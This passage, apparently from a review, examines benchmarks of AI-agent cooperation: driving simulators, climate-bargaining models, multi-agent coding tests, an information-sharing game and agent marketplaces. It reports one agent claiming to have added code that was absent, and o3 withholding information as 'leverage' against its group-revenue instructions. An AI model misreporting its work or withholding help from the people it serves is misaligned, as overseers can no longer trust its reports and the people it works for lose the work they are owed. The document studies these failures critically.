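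### New to the agent, familiar to the designer

All these tests confront an agent with something new, but they keep a good deal the same.

| Test | New to the agent | Same as in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, 2019 | Human partners | Kitchen, rules and rewards |
| Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues | Partners and kitchens | Rules and rewards |
| Melting Pot | Partners | Substrate |
| Concordia contest | Partners, times, places and number of players | The five kinds of situation |
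| Alem, language models | World and the places where agents must coordinate | Partners, except in two mixed teams |

The language models hadn't practised in alem, so in one sense everything about it was new to them. But the prompt explained its rules, and every task came from the same generator. Tessera and colleagues call the benchmark "open-ended" because its set of goals is very large, though they note that the set is finite.

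A held-out test supports conclusions about the range of cases it was drawn from. If an agent succeeds in 100 generated kitchens, it will very probably succeed in the next one that the same program generates. Testing it in another thousand would make this more certain, but would not show how it would do in settings the program doesn't generate, such as a kitchen with a dishwasher or an office. Similarly, the 14 scenarios in Concordia can support a claim about other strikes, pubs and fruit markets by the same designers, but they only weakly support a claim about "general cooperative intelligence", which the contest's organisers say their method measures.

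A stricter split could strengthen the claim. Teams could develop their agents on four of the substrates and take the final test on the fifth, so that an agent built on haggling and strikes would have to deal with a village alliance for the first time. If the same agents ranked highest whichever substrate was left out, it would be reasonable to conclude that their ability extends beyond any one type of situation. Melting Pot agents that work in only one substrate can't take this test, but language models can, because they can read the description of any situation.

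Even then, all five situations would come from people writing tests of cooperation, who make sure that there is something to gain from cooperating, that the agent can find it, and that a program can recognise it. The Concordia organisers told contestants that the scenarios had these properties, so a contestant's agent could start by looking for the cooperative option. Nobody has checked that Ruth and Daniel's problem has a cooperative solution. A colleague who asks for help may really need it, may be passing on work they don't want, or may be about to cancel the project. A test can support claims about situations like theirs only if it includes held-out cases that its designers didn't invent.

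## Can test environments be built from records of real situations?

Records of real situations are one source of cases that no test designer invented. A researcher puts an agent in the place of one party and takes the setting and, where possible, the other parties' behaviour from the records. Some subjects are better recorded than others. Sensors on cars record traffic several times a second. Economists have good figures on countries' output and emissions, but much less information on what each country's negotiators would accept. For an alliance between two companies, researchers have to work out from old documents how much each firm needed the other.

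### Nine seconds of traffic

*Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) is a driving simulator built from recordings made by the sensor-equipped cars of Waymo, a self-driving car company. Each recording lasts nine seconds. After the first second, agents take over up to 20 of the vehicles. Each agent then has eight seconds to reach the place where the human driver ended up, at about the same speed and without hitting anything. It sees only what lies within 80 metres in a 120-degree cone and isn't hidden behind another vehicle. Without the time limit, an agent could solve the scenes by creeping forward.

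Even these recordings have gaps. The Waymo car recorded only what its sensors could see, so other vehicles appear and disappear, and the state of the traffic lights is often unclear. Vinitsky and colleagues dropped every scene with traffic lights, which left 134,453 of 487,004 recordings. They also removed all pedestrians and cyclists because their movements are hard to model. Some of the goals look odd. An agent may have to stop in the middle of a motorway because a human driver stopped there, probably behind a queue that the sensors missed. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' paths, 4.9% of the vehicles registered a collision. Real drivers can hardly have crashed that often, so the figure gives an idea of how much error the data contain.

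The best agents learned by trial and error in 10,000 scenes. In new scenes, they reached their goals 71.7% of the time and collided 20.3% of the time. Agents that learned by imitating the human drivers did much worse, reaching their goals 25.3% of the time and colliding 38.2% of the time. As a rough measure of interaction, the researchers counted how often a vehicle's recorded path crossed another's. Only about a quarter of vehicles had any crossings, and agents did worse when their vehicle had more of them. The average score therefore mostly reflects vehicles that had little need to coordinate with others.

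Agents have improved a great deal since then. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that self-play across thousands of Waymo scenes has produced agents that reach their goals more than 99% of the time with very few collisions. This result appears to come from *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025).

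### Recorded drivers do not react

In Nocturne, any vehicle that no agent controls repeats its recorded movements, whatever happens around it. Suppose a recording shows a car and a van reaching a junction together, and an agent takes the place of the car's driver. If no agent controls the van, it will move as it did in the recording, even if the car now moves differently.

| The van in the recording | The agent | Result in the replay | Likely result with a live driver |
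|---|---|---|---|
| Went first | Goes first as well | The two collide | The van brakes |
| Gave way | Waits | The van stays put until its recorded moment to move | The van takes the gap |
| Gave way | Pushes in recklessly | The van gives way | The van may not give way |

The replay is reliable only if the agent does roughly what the human driver did. If it does anything else, scoring it correctly requires knowing how the van's driver would have responded, and the recording doesn't contain that. In the first row, the agent may get a worse score than it deserves. In the third, it isn't penalized for bullying.

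The difficulty grows the longer the encounter lasts and the more closely the parties respond to each other. Eight seconds of replay on an open road may do little harm, but in a negotiation a single new offer can make every recorded reply useless. For example, if Daniel once answered Ruth's proposal with "Thursday is fine", his answer makes no sense as a reply to an agent that has just proposed Tuesday.

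### 1.6 billion kilometres of practice

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving agent without human data, then tested it on benchmarks that use recorded traffic. The agent learned in a simulator called Gigaflow, which randomly stretched and mirrored eight artificial maps. Up to 150 road users shared each map, including cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and a single policy controlled them all.

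Every road user gained reward for reaching its destination and lost reward for things like collisions and running red lights. The program gave each one a different mix of these rewards, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. Each agent had access only to its own mix, so it had to learn to cope with other drivers without knowing their habits in advance. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

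The researchers then tested the agent on three benchmarks without further training. CARLA has routes of 1 to 3 km with hand-designed hazards. nuPlan and Waymax have scenarios of 8 to 14 seconds that start from recordings of real traffic. On each benchmark, the agent beat the best previous program, which other researchers had designed or trained specifically for that benchmark.

In nuPlan, the agent had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The researchers attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving, and two to other vehicles that ran a light. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, or about 0.4%. They blamed 55.6% of these on the benchmark's own cars, some of which swerved into the agent. Another 41.7% happened in scenarios that began with a collision already under way, typically with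 a pedestrian. They held the agent responsible for only five. The researchers were judging their own agent, but they released videos of every case. If they are right, the agent drives so well that most of its remaining collisions are due to faults in the benchmarks.

The abstract describes the tests as taking place "amidst human drivers", which is misleading. In both nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars run on versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed mainly according to the gap to the vehicle in front. Cars in nuPlan keep to the middle of the lane, while those in Waymax follow the recorded drivers' paths. The benchmarks take the roads, the starting positions and, in Waymax, the routes from real traffic, but no person responds to the agent. The study shows that skills learned in one artificial world can transfer to others built partly from records. Cusumano-Towner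 and colleagues say that all their work was in simulation and that they can't yet make claims about physical roads.

The paper's most striking figure, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, is weaker evidence of cooperation with strangers. It comes from Gigaflow itself, where the same policy controlled every road user and the researchers had set them all to put safety first. The agent's score on a measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded human driving is better evidence. It scored 0.62, higher than several programs that had learned from human data.

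### Why driving may be a favourable case

Self-play worked surprisingly well for driving, given that self-play agents in Overcooked failed with human partners. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not test which features of driving explain the difference, but several probably helped.

Nearly every driver wants to arrive soon and not crash. A programmer can write those goals down, so the rewards in the simulator are close to what matters on the road. It would be harder to write down what Ruth and Daniel want from their report.

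Many traffic conventions are also visible in lanes, stop lines and traffic lights, so agents have less need to invent a private code for who should go where. nuPlan includes both left-hand and right-hand traffic. Mirroring a training map turns one into the other, so the agent probably learned to follow the lanes instead of favouring one side.

An agent can predict much of what another driver is about to do from their position and speed, and most encounters between drivers end within seconds without promises or explanations. An unsure agent can usually slow down safely, even if this annoys the people behind. By contrast, a cook who waits in Overcooked may hold up the whole kitchen.

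Finally, programmers know how vehicles move and can simulate them with little computation, so an agent can practise with a wide variety of other drivers. The amount of practice mattered. In a diagnostic test where several lanes had to merge into one, the agents succeeded only sometimes after about 3 million km of training, but reliably after about 90 million.

More recent work suggests the result may be fragile. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used ideas from Gigaflow to train agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The aim is to use them in real traffic there. The agents did worse than Gigaflow's on CARLA and Waymax. One likely reason is that they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, a natural habit for agents that have practised mostly with copies of themselves. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably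 and fail to coordinate safely with people. To address this, it rewards agents during self-play for driving like a model trained on human data.

It is also unclear how much cooperation the driving benchmarks require. *DriveZero* (2026) compared agents that trained by self-play with an agent that was the only learner in its traffic. Across six evaluations, self-play gave no consistent advantage. The lone learner may have learned what it needed from the programmed traffic, but the evaluations may also contain few situations in which drivers have to reach an understanding. The human drivers in Dafoe and colleagues' example inched forward at a junction to assert themselves, which a car won't do if it sets its speed by a formula for following the vehicle in front.

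### Real economies and invented bargaining

Climate policy is a social dilemma, because each country pays for its own emission cuts while all countries share the benefit. Economists study it with integrated assessment models, which calculate how economic activity leads to emissions, how emissions lead to warming, and how warming harms the economy. One of the best known is RICE, which divides the world into regions. William Nordhaus and Zili Yang published it in 1996.

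RICE-N, first released in 2022, adds negotiation to this model and lets an AI agent control each region. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of it. Each step covers five years, and the regions negotiate before they make their economic decisions (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). The agents learn their strategies by trial and error, whereas the original RICE calculates a solution directly.

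The economic and climate parts of RICE-N come from an established model, but its designers made up the bargaining rules, and these affect the results. The survey reports that having regions bargain in pairs led to materially different climate and economic outcomes from having them form a club, even though the underlying economy was the same. We therefore can't use *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* to predict what real governments would agree to without evidence about which rules are closer to real negotiations. Other researchers have added further rules. In *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations* (2023), the 27 agents of RICE-N bargain in groups modelled on customs unions.

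The latest work in this line has a more detailed climate but simpler countries. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, use a fast approximation of an existing climate model to calculate the warming from each year's emissions. Four identical countries then play from 2016 to 2085. Each year has three stages:

1. Each country offers every other country a deal, consisting of a promise about its own effort to cut methane and a request about the other's. Effort can be 0, 0.5 or 1.
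2. Each country accepts or rejects the offers it has received.
3. Each country chooses how much to cut emissions and how much to spend on protection from climate damage. If its methane effort falls short of the highest commitment it has accepted, it pays a fixed penalty.

Each country has a small incentive to free-ride. In the setting with medium climate damage, each country scores −21.78 if all make the same fixed effort (scores are negative because they measure costs, so higher is better). If one country does less, its score rises by 0.09 to −21.69, and the scores of the other three each fall by 0.09 to −21.87.

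The researchers trained the agents three times for each level of penalty, again with medium damage.

| Penalty | Joint score, excluding penalties | Peak warming (°C) | Average accepted commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54 to 1.56 | not reported |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47 to 1.48 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47 | 0.19 to 0.83 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47 to 1.48 | 0.00 to 0.32 |

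Agreements without penalties did little good, and the agents scored worse than the joint −87.12 they would have got if they had all made the fixed effort. With low penalties they beat that score, although they still broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments. With medium penalties they broke none. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that very high penalties discourage countries from making ambitious commitments. The agents did accept weaker commitments, but the evidence that high penalties do harm is thin, because peak warming hardly changed and the best of the three runs scored almost as well as the runs with lower penalties.

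The penalty also requires someone to observe each country's effort and enforce payment. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues point out that the Paris Agreement has no such authority and relies on transparency, reputation and reciprocity. They also acknowledge that the countries in their work are identical, while differences in income and bargaining power dominate real talks. They call their work a proof of concept and don't claim to predict what countries will do.

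Other projects use more data to define the parties. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has 12 agents that represent groups of real countries, and starts from data for 2015. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) turns position papers into negotiation games, so the parties' aims come from documents that people wrote for a negotiation. But the position papers come from an exercise in which participants represented countries, so they show what people thought a country would want, and the researchers do not treat them as state policy.

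### Fitting a model to Samsung and Sony

Companies that make something together often compete over how to divide the profits, which management researchers call "coopetition". *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) presents twenty environments based on this idea, in which agents repeatedly choose how much of their resources to put into cooperation. Sixteen are general models of problems such as rebuilding trust after a crisis. Pant and Yu fitted the other four to the histories of Samsung and Sony's joint venture in LCD screens, the alliance between Renault and Nissan, the Apache web server project and Apple's App Store.

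The fitting relies on a number between 0 and 1 for how much weight each party gives to the other's payoff. From historical sources, Pant and Yu set Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff at 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony's at 0.64, because Sony depended more on Samsung's factories than Samsung did on Sony. A firm's total utility is its own payoff plus the weighted payoff of its partner:

utility = own payoff + weight × partner's payoff

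Suppose a step costs the firm that takes it 10 and brings its partner 15. Sony would take the step, since −10 + 0.86 × 15 = 2.9, but Samsung would not, since −10 + 0.64 × 15 = −0.4.

However, the weights from the historical sources affect agents' rewards only if whoever runs the test chooses to use them. The tester can instead give each agent only its own payoff, in which case neither firm would take the step, or the average payoff of everyone involved, in which case both would.

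It is also unclear what the weights mean. A firm that depends on a partner's factory needs the factory to keep running, but it doesn't necessarily value each pound of the partner's profit at 86p, and it might be glad to pay the partner less. The theory treats dependence as concern for the partner, and the archives can't show that this is correct.

Two analysts compared the simulated events with the historical ones, using a list of up to 60 points. The Samsung–Sony model scored 98.3%, or 59 out of 60, though one of the paper's tables gives 58. The App Store model scored 87.3%, Apache 86.7% and Renault–Nissan 81.7%.

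A model that can't roughly reproduce a case with any plausible settings is a poor model of that case. But when a model does fit, other models may fit just as well. Suppose that cooperation between two firms grew for five years and then declined. A model in which the firms gradually lost trust in each other could reproduce this, and so could one in which the first firm built its own factory and no longer needed the second. The second firm should reassure its partner if the cause was lost trust, but offer better terms if it was the new factory.

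One case also can't show how widely the settings apply. The weights for Samsung and Sony provide little evidence about two other electronics firms, let alone two colleagues with a deadline. Pant and Yu describe the four cases as "existence proofs" rather than representative samples. The model's fit with history doesn't show that a high-scoring agent would be a good partner in a real alliance, because the analysts didn't compare agents' scores with anything outside the model.

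Some of the behaviour in these environments comes from the equations rather than from history. Pant and Yu tested whether an agent could gain at its partners' expense by cooperating for at least half of the game and then suddenly stopping. In 504 tests across the benchmark, it never could. Reducing cooperation gradually near the end worked in 6 of the 20 environments, but the gain was at most 0.41%. An agent that cooperated to the end may therefore have had little reason to stop.

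### Where the reactions come from

Records don't show how the other parties would react to a new agent, so designers need another source for those reactions, such as the formulas used in nuPlan and Waymax. Formulas are easy to inspect, but they can fail in situations their designers didn't foresee. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute more than half of their Waymax collisions to such failures.

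Another option is to train a model on records of how people behave, as *SPACeR* does for driving. Such a model can capture habits that nobody would think to write into a formula. But the people in the records were responding to other people. If an AI agent behaves in ways that no human driver does, the records don't show how people would respond. The model's predictions may then be wrong, and an agent that trains against it may learn to exploit the errors.

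In the climate simulations, the other parties are learning agents, which respond to whatever the others do. But they learn to respond in whatever way earns the most reward under the designer's rules, and agents that learn together may develop habits that work only with one another. Using live people or independent AI systems avoids these problems, and some researchers now give language-model agents shared tasks in which the other participants choose their own responses.

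Researchers who have to model the reactions can at least check how much their assumptions matter by changing the model and seeing whether the result holds. It largely held in driving, where the Gigaflow agent did well in three benchmarks that control the other traffic in different ways. All three use programmed rules, though, so the check doesn't cover human drivers. In RICE-N, changing the bargaining rules changed the outcome.

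Records are more useful for choosing situations than for supplying reactions. They can show how often drivers' paths cross, which regions emit the most and which partner in an alliance depends more on the other. Brunswik wanted experimenters to take this information from the world, and it remains valid even when a new agent does something nobody in the records did.

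## What happens when AI agents are given shared work instead of a game?

Researchers can give live AI agents work that people are paid to do, and judge the result as a customer would. If Ruth and Daniel were AI agents, the researchers would give each of them half of the report to write, and check on Friday whether the client could use it. Neither agent would earn points for sharing figures or keeping a promise, but the halves wouldn't fit together unless they did such things.

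Unlike the organisers of the Concordia contest, researchers using this design don't need to decide in advance which strategies count as cooperative. But when a report is bad, they can't tell from the report alone whether the writers failed to cooperate or lacked writing skill. Programming suits the design well because programmers already use automatic tests to check whether code works.

### Two programmers, one codebase

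Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, built 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task gives two agents the same version of a library's code and asks each of them to add a different feature. In one task, both features change the step in which a program saves images, and one of them adds backups. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features, so they know that the features can coexist. But in 77.3% of the tasks, their separate solutions for the two features conflict. A test goes as follows:

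1. Each agent gets a private copy of the code and a description of its own feature only.
2. The agents work at the same time, with up to 100 actions each. They can message each other whenever they like but can't see each other's code.
3. A program merges the two sets of changes. If they clash, a small AI model tries to resolve trivial differences, such as indentation.
4. If the merge succeeds, the researchers run tests for both features, which the agents have never seen. The pair passes only if the merged code passes all of them.

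For comparison, the researchers gave both features to a single agent. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as many as one agent working alone. Across the five models tested, the success rate was on average 30% lower for pairs than for single agents.

On 46 tasks, success fell as groups grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unsurprising if each extra agent adds another feature that can go wrong. If agents succeed independently, the two-agent result means each succeeds about 83% of the time. At that rate, three agents would all succeed 57% of the time and four 47%, so the actual decline was steeper.

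The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others. Yet pairs that could send messages did not pass significantly more tasks than pairs that couldn't. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents mostly settled who would edit which lines and neglected what the code should do. In one case, two agents agreed on their line numbers but never discussed the values that both features would use.

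The researchers also read the records of 50 failed attempts and assigned each failure a main cause.

- In 42%, one agent had explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent undertook to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code didn't contain it.
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange something they needed to know. For example, one asked which approach the other preferred and got no answer.

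These causes are less definite than they sound. The agent that didn't deliver its check may have forgotten to write it or believed it already had. It had nothing to gain by cheating, since a failed merge counted against both agents. A broken promise in *CooperBench* is therefore evidence that an agent is unreliable, but hardly evidence that it would exploit a partner.

### How much depends on the tools?

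Human programmers can usually see each other's code, because they share it through a program such as git, which lets them fetch and inspect each other's changes. In a comparison on 50 of the tasks, reported on the benchmark's website, CooperBench, pairs of agents that could only send messages passed 13, a single agent passed 24, and pairs that also shared a git repository passed 28. Much of the apparent inability to cooperate thus disappeared when the agents could see each other's work.

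It is less clear whether pairs with git do better than one agent. A later report on the website, CooperBench (2026), treats differences of up to 7 percentage points as noise in runs of this size, and the gap between 24 and 28 is only 8 points. In results for GPT-5.5 on nearly the full benchmark, published in May, the single agent did slightly better (CooperBench, 2026).

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Share |
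|---|---|---|
| Two agents that share code through git | 329 of 645 | 51% |
| One agent with both features | 362 of 652 | 56% |
| A lead and a member, with a task list and shared notes | 390 of 636 | 61% |

Sharing code also created a new way to fail. In 32% of the pairs with git, the two agents copied each other's work until they submitted identical changes, which contained one feature and lacked the other. The arrangement with a lead avoids this because the lead waits for the member to finish and then combines the two features. It probably succeeds because one agent does the combining, so it is weaker evidence that two equals can agree on how to combine their work.

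Newer models still do badly in the original kind of pair. *Relic* (2026), which presents a system for organising groups of agents, reports a comparison on 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. One agent passed 26 tasks, an ordinary pair passed 13, and a pair organised by Relic, with neither agent permanently in the lead, passed 28. The same model can therefore look like a poor teammate or a competent one, depending on the software around it. Relic's results for the full benchmark cover only 469 tasks and leave out those it counts as broken. Broken tasks would lower scores for pairs and single agents alike.

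Someone choosing software to use can go by the score of the whole system. It is harder for a researcher to learn about the model's own disposition or skill from that score, because a shared task list, a view of the partner's code and a better division of labour can all raise it without changing the model.

### Good halves that don't fit

One way to separate cooperation from skill is to test each agent's half of the work before joining the halves. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this with 155 pairs of programming requests. Each agent works for a different developer and, in the basic version, doesn't know that the other agent exists. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters while another wants to be able to sort it in descending order, so both agents rewrite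 the same line.

The researchers call requests like these contradictory because their obvious solutions clash, even though a single solution could satisfy both. In complementary tasks, the two pieces of code have to work together. They might fail to if, for example, one produces a list when the other expects a dictionary, which stores data differently. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests on 85 of the tasks.

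| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, told that a partner exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and the partner's request | 56% | 83% |

Six combinations of open models and agent software showed the same pattern. Their average fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two unaware agents on contradictory tasks, and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

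When the single agent failed, the cause was nearly always competence, such as putting the logic in the wrong function. When two agents worked on contradictory requests at the same time, in 58% of the failures each agent's half passed its own tests, but no way of merging the halves passed both sets. When Mediratta and colleagues let agents use the tests to correct their work, the single agent succeeded on 98% of contradictory tasks, but two unaware agents succeeded on only 38%. Better programming alone would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

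The last row of the table suggests that the agents mainly lacked knowledge of what the other developer wanted. They could have asked, but messages alone closed little of the gap. Even after agreeing on a good design, some pairs failed because each agent left the merging to the other. But in the last arrangement, both agents were also told to solve the two requests together, so either could have done the whole job alone, and some of the arrangement's success may come from duplicating the single agent.

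Agents working in turns did nearly as well as a single agent, since the second agent could see what was already there. On contradictory tasks, however, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of handovers. The first developer's request survived in 37% of those cases, compared with 73% of the others. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common. The records suggest that the agents replaced these edits because they took them for failed attempts at their own task and didn't notice that they served someone else's purpose.

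### When helping costs nothing

The programmers' failures look more like confusion than reluctance, but a test that checks only the finished work can't rule out reluctance. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a simpler task to tell the two apart. Ten copies of one model work together for twenty rounds. They start with different pieces of information, 100 in all, and each agent always has two jobs that need four pieces each. A public list shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished jobs as often as it likes. A sender keeps its own copy, so it loses nothing by helping.

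Each completed job earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but every agent's instructions are to maximise the group's total revenue. The best policy is to ask for whatever is missing, send whatever others ask for and submit each job as soon as it is ready. A job then takes two rounds, one to ask and one to submit, so ten agents with two jobs each at a time can finish about 200 jobs in twenty rounds. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204.

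The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out why models fell short. In one version, the system asked for every missing piece, and the agents only had to help. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. Scores are percentages of the simple program's result.

| Model | Full task | Asking automated | Answering automated |
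|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly in the full task, for opposite reasons. Flash helped when asked but was bad at asking and submitting. o3 did almost everything right when it could count on answers, so it evidently understood the task, but groups of o3 agents made almost no progress when they had to supply the answers themselves. In 39.3% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this. A model's notes may not reveal what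 caused its choices, but o3's notes are consistent with its behaviour.

The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. It truthfully answered 94.6% of requests in the full task, which suggests it was willing to help. Yet its score dropped from 50.4 to 17.2 when the system made the requests instead, which should have made the task easier. The system sent requests to every holder of every missing piece in every round. Yadav and colleagues attribute the shortfall to withholding and delay, but o3-mini may have answered late because it had too many requests to handle.

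The researchers tested two remedies. In one test, they paid agents $1,000 for each piece they sent, which nearly tripled the output of o3, from 34 jobs to about 100. In a separate test, they spelled out the best policy in the instructions, including that agents should send what others ask for. GPT-5-mini's output rose by 75% with the payment and by 99% with the clearer instructions. If it had understood what the researchers wanted and only lacked a motive, the payment should have helped it more than the instructions did. Perhaps it took a task about revenue as an invitation to trade, and so misunderstood the goal rather than the mechanics. The experiment doesn't separate that kind of misunderstanding from unwillingness.

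The task is also highly stylised. The pieces of information don't matter to anybody, and it is still a game, though one without the temptation to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But in an office, answering a colleague takes time that Daniel could have spent on his own section. All the models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The method of automating one side should work just as well on newer models.

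### Longer jobs and bigger teams

A shared job may last long enough for plans to go out of date. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents, with limits of 25 to 55 rounds. The setting is an online role-playing game, so the work resembles a real job only in its structure, in which specialists depend on one another for supplies. In one task, miners dig ore and coal, a smelter turns these into iron bars, and smiths forge weapons from the bars. Each agent takes one action per round and gets information about what the others are doing only from what it observes nearby and what they tell it.

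Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and a version of DeepSeek R1 20%. The newer Muse-Glimmer-30B reached 38%. GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many messages as Gemini. The largest group of Gemini's communication errors, 37.7%, was out-of-date or redundant messages, such as asking for sticks to make a staff that the wizard had already made.

Shu and colleagues also measured how much of the team's effort was useful. They started from the action that completed the task and worked backwards, using a language model to judge which earlier actions had made it possible. In the tasks that Gemini completed, 61% of its agents' actions contributed. The average across all tasks was 32%, but this counts every action in a failed task as useless, even if the action was sound and a later step caused the failure. Their conclusion that less than a third of the agents'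 actions contributed to success is therefore misleading.

Unlike the programmers in *CooperBench*, these teams did better than a single agent. On a subset of 35 tasks that the researchers used for other comparisons, the normal team completed 54.3%. One agent with all the roles and items completed 28.6%, and a team that couldn't talk completed 22.9%. These two percentages fit the same subset but can't come from 100 tasks. The advantage over the single agent may also come from taking more actions. If the single agent could also act only once per round, a team of ten had ten times as many actions.

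Having the right information made as much difference as having teammates. The success rate on the 35 tasks fell from 54.3% to 29.4% when agents had no documents on recipes and the location of materials. Even when one agent could read every message and direct the others, the team succeeded only 60% of the time. Many failures in long tasks probably come from poor planning or missing facts, so a low score doesn't directly measure how well the agents cooperate.

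### Buyers and sellers

The agents in all these tasks share a single goal or have goals they can all achieve. Even in the contradictory programming tasks, neither developer loses anything if the other gets their feature. This resembles everyday life, in which the Dutch participants seldom reported conflict. But such tasks can't show whether an agent would keep a promise once doing so went against its own interests. Testing that requires parties with conflicting goals, such as buyers and sellers.

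Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. In the larger version, 100 invented customers order meals from 300 invented restaurants. The buyer's agent has to find a restaurant with the right dishes and features, such as outdoor seating, and agree on a price. The customer's gain is:

gain = value of the meal (if it meets every requirement, otherwise 0) − price paid

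The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the dishes. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain when given only the three best matches for each request. They did worse with an ordinary search, and worse still with longer lists of results. When the list grew from 3 results to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

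This score measures how well the buyers do, which is only part of cooperation. The joint gain to the customer and the restaurant depends on whether the agent finds a suitable meal, and the price only determines how they split that gain. Suppose a suitable meal is worth $40 to the customer, and ignore the cost of the food. At a price of $18, the customer gains $22 and the restaurant gains $18. At $22, the customer gains $18 and the restaurant gains $22, so the total is still $40. If the agent buys an unsuitable meal for $18, the customer loses the $18 that the restaurant receives, and the joint gain is zero.

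In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and a Claude agent with a $100 budget then bargained on their behalf for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees handed over the goods. They rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

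Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which nobody exchanged anything. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest Claude model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance. Users' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent has served them well.

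The price differences show that Opus bargained better, but its users' gains on price came at the other party's expense. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Opus might have found more trades that suited both sides, or it might have taken trades from the other agents. The totals don't suggest that it increased trade overall. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals. The other three markets averaged about 199, although one of them was also all Opus.

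Trade is also harder to judge by its results than programming. Code either passes its tests or fails them, but a deal improves joint welfare only if the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Anthropic's published results concentrate on deals, prices and satisfaction. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, but because AI agents did the trading in all four markets, there is no way to tell whether the employees would have done better by themselves.

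## How could a benchmark be shown to predict cooperation outside it?

Programming in pairs and haggling over a meal look far more like everyday work than the Prisoner's Dilemma does. Psychologists call this resemblance face validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that a test has face validity if it appears at first sight to represent what it is meant to measure. But researchers can judge a test's appearance without comparing its scores with later behaviour, so face validity is no evidence of predictive validity.

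The fishing game in Zanzibar looked realistic, yet the village that cooperated more in it fished less sustainably. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 cases from education, healthcare and software engineering, and similarly finds that AI systems with strong benchmark scores were often not reliably useful in practice. A collection of cases can't show how common this is, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour.

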